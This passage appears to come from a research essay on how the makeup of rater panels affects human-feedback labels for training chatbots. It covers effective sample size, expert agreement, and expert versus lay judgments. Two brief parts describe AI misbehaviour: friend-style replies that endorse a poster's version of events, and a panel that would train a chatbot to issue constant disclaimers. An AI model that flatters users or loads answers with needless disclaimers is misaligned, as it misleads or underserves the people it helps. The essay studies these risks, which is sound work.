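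Researchers responded by recruiting more varied raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people in 75 countries for PRISM. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, followed in 2025. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions on the same prompt differ. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. More conversations per person help a model learn individual tastes, but adding new people would tell a developer more about the population.

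Even a large, international group of raters can be narrow. PRISM includes raters from many countries, but *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, criticizes it for lacking diverse values and tilting strongly towards Western countries. It adds that PRISM has too few examples to adapt a model to a single country. *PLURAL*'s dataset has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

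The earlier formula gives the most that each group of raters could be worth if ρ were 0.1 and each person gave an unlimited number of labels:

| Raters | People | Maximum effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical expert panel | 20 | 200 |
| InstructGPT | 40 | 400 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 36,030 |

### How often experts agree with each other

If experts in a field nearly always agreed, a panel of five could represent the whole profession. GDPval provides one of the broadest tests of whether they do. Experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work in their own field without being told which came from a model and which from a professional. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain any disagreement.

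Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict, and as half agreeing if only one of them called a tie. Agreement was 70.8%, while choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would have given 56%. Part of the disagreement was about taste, since graders often considered style, formatting and aesthetics as well as accuracy. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so experts may agree less about the output of today's models.

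Expertise clearly doesn't bring consensus. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared AI-written research reports agreed with each other only 58% of the time, though the test covered just ten pairs. InstructGPT's contract labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, but the two figures come from different tasks and ways of counting, so they don't show that experts agree less than contractors.

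Not all of this disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students per pair. The two students made the same choice (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. The same students also scored each answer separately on another occasion, and those scores implied the same choice as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed. A developer who treats every split vote as a clash of values will therefore mistake a good deal of noise for real differences in values.

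Other disagreements are more stable. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health questions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Only about 20% of the variation in their correctness ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters. This percentage also tends to be low when most answers are about equally good, so the psychiatrists may have agreed more than it suggests.

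The psychiatrists disagreed most predictably about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One of them, Expert C in Jafari and colleagues' paper, gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this point. In an interview, Expert C explained that an answer earned a high mark only if the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C's average mark was 2.1 and Expert A's was 3.8, and neither psychiatrist's rule would produce the midpoint of the two.

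Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists. A developer with a panel this small could happen to hire two people who think like Expert C. Its chatbot would then learn to issue constant disclaimers, and the developer might believe it had followed the profession's standard. The raters also disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit disorder, so the panel's makeup mattered more where mistakes could do more harm.

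### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

In the most relevant comparisons, experts and lay people judge the same text. Not all of these comparisons count preference labels, but they suggest what each group notices.

Experts can recognize behavior that lay people overlook. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. For each post, it wrote a default reply, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people then looked for such endorsement in the replies. A majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 (60%) of the 30 cases that both trained raters had identified.

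The lay raters also judged the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, so their ratings would have provided little basis for training a reward model to penalize endorsement. It is less clear whether a reward model should penalize it, since Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone can be appropriate if they have been treated unfairly. The trained raters themselves agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a score of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also didn't rate how helpful the replies were, so the experiment doesn't show that experts would have preferred different ones.

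The gap between experts and crowds was much wider on text summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares both groups' ratings on several criteria. On consistency, or whether a summary is faithful to its source, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, where 0 is chance. An open model, Gemma 3, scored 0.65. Differences in values are unlikely to explain the crowd's result, because a summary either matches its source or doesn't. The crowd may have misunderstood the criterion or rated carelessly.

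Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between the two groups. Their 150 lay people and 23 therapists rated answers to real mental health questions, some written by therapists and some by models, without being told that models were involved. Both groups tended to rate the models' answers higher, including on overall liking, though the therapists' results were statistically weaker, partly because there were so few therapists. A developer who only wanted to know which kind of answer people liked would have reached the same conclusion from either group, and the lay people would have cost much less. However, choosing between a model's answer and a therapist's is probably easier than choosing between two models' answers.

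A panel can also differ from the people its labels affect in ways other than education. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026, *Whose Assessment of Distress?*) studied posts from six Reddit communities, including veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Members of each group and outsiders judged whether the writers were in distress. Members matched their community's overall verdict 82.3% of the time and outsiders matched it 80.5% of the time, so membership made little difference on average.

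Some gaps were larger than the average. In a random subset of the posts, outsiders judged that 86.3% of the veterans' posts were seeking support, while veterans put the figure at 62.7%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the same subset, non-binary raters had about three times the outsiders' odds of matching their community's verdict on distress, and this result remained significant after the correction. Part of each gap may come from context, because only the members knew which community a post came from. The raters were also judging people's posts, not a chatbot's replies to them. Still, a panel of 20 could easily include no one from groups like these.

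### Experts for facts, the public for values

One compromise would be to have experts decide whether a dosage is correct and a broad sample of people decide how a chatbot should handle politics or how much risk is acceptable. Coyne recommends a version of this in which each quality gets its own label.

A split would also let the developer process each kind of label differently. On questions of fact, it can compare raters with known answers, check whether they agree and use the majority answer. On questions about what the public prefers, Coyne argues that it should skip both checks and record the share of people on each side. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of pairs on which their raters disagreed most, agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.64. If those disagreements had been about values, dropping the pairs would have hidden the differences a developer wants to measure.

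A small panel suits factual questions reasonably well. The developer wants to know whether a dose is safe, not what share of doctors believe it is, so a few competent people who judge independently may be enough. The effective sample size matters much more for questions where the developer wants to measure the range of opinion.

This split is hard to carry out in practice. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed about correctness as well as about chatbots' proper role. They also had trouble judging distinct questions separately. Their ratings of a potential harm's severity and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, although a severe outcome can be very unlikely. GDPval's experts likewise let formatting influence their verdicts. A developer who asks doctors only about correctness may still get labels that partly reflect the doctors' taste.

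More specific questions would probably help. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Nonspecialist human raters then applied the criteria and reached substantial agreement. Experts can therefore contribute their knowledge without labeling every reply. But whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as a good answer, so the criteria may contain the experts' values as well as their knowledge.

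A developer must decide what to do when accuracy and acceptability conflict. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Verity declined to prescribe medication. Participants expected medical advice to lead to some treatment, so they found Verity less useful and Max more credible. Doctors might reasonably rate Verity higher for accuracy, while many patients would choose Max.

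Suppose experts score the accurate answer 0.9 for correctness and the popular one 0.6, while the public scores them 0.4 and 0.8 for acceptability. If the developer gives correctness a weight w, then

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × acceptability

The accurate answer wins if w is above 57%, and the popular one wins if it is below. So w decides the outcome, and neither the experts nor the public chose it. Coyne concedes that his proposal doesn't solve this problem, but replies that any method that produces a single reward already contains such a weighting, usually a hidden one.

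A developer could avoid weights by letting experts reject answers with serious errors and asking the public to choose among the rest. This would work well when an answer gives the wrong dosage. For mild back pain, doctors could instead estimate how often it signals something dangerous, and a broad sample could see that estimate before choosing between the two replies. Someone must still decide which errors are serious enough to reject an answer, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Coyne cites evidence that labels for separate qualities train better models than overall labels do, but that evidence doesn't address having different people judge different qualities.

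### When a crowd's labels come from one model

The public half of the split needs many different people, but crowd workers who copy one chatbot count, in effect, as a single rater who has given a huge number of labels. When raters contribute unequal numbers, k in the earlier formula becomes the sum of the squares of those numbers divided by n, so one very prolific rater counts heavily. With 10,000 labels and ρ still at 0.1, the effective sample sizes are:

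| Share of labels that carry one model's choice | 500 crowd raters | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,450 | 196 |
| 1% | 3,380 | 200 |
| 10% | 800 | 195 |
| 25% | 155 | 109 |

The experts' figure rises slightly at 1% because the formula counts the model as a 21st rater. A 1% share, about the rate of assisted submissions on Prolific, barely lowers the crowd's figure. But at 25%, the figure for the 500 crowd raters falls below that of 20 unaided experts. The calculation favors the model by assuming that its tastes are no more unusual than a randomly chosen person's.

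Using different chatbots would probably preserve only some of the crowd's variety. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had several language models label their data, the models tended to agree with each other more than the students did.
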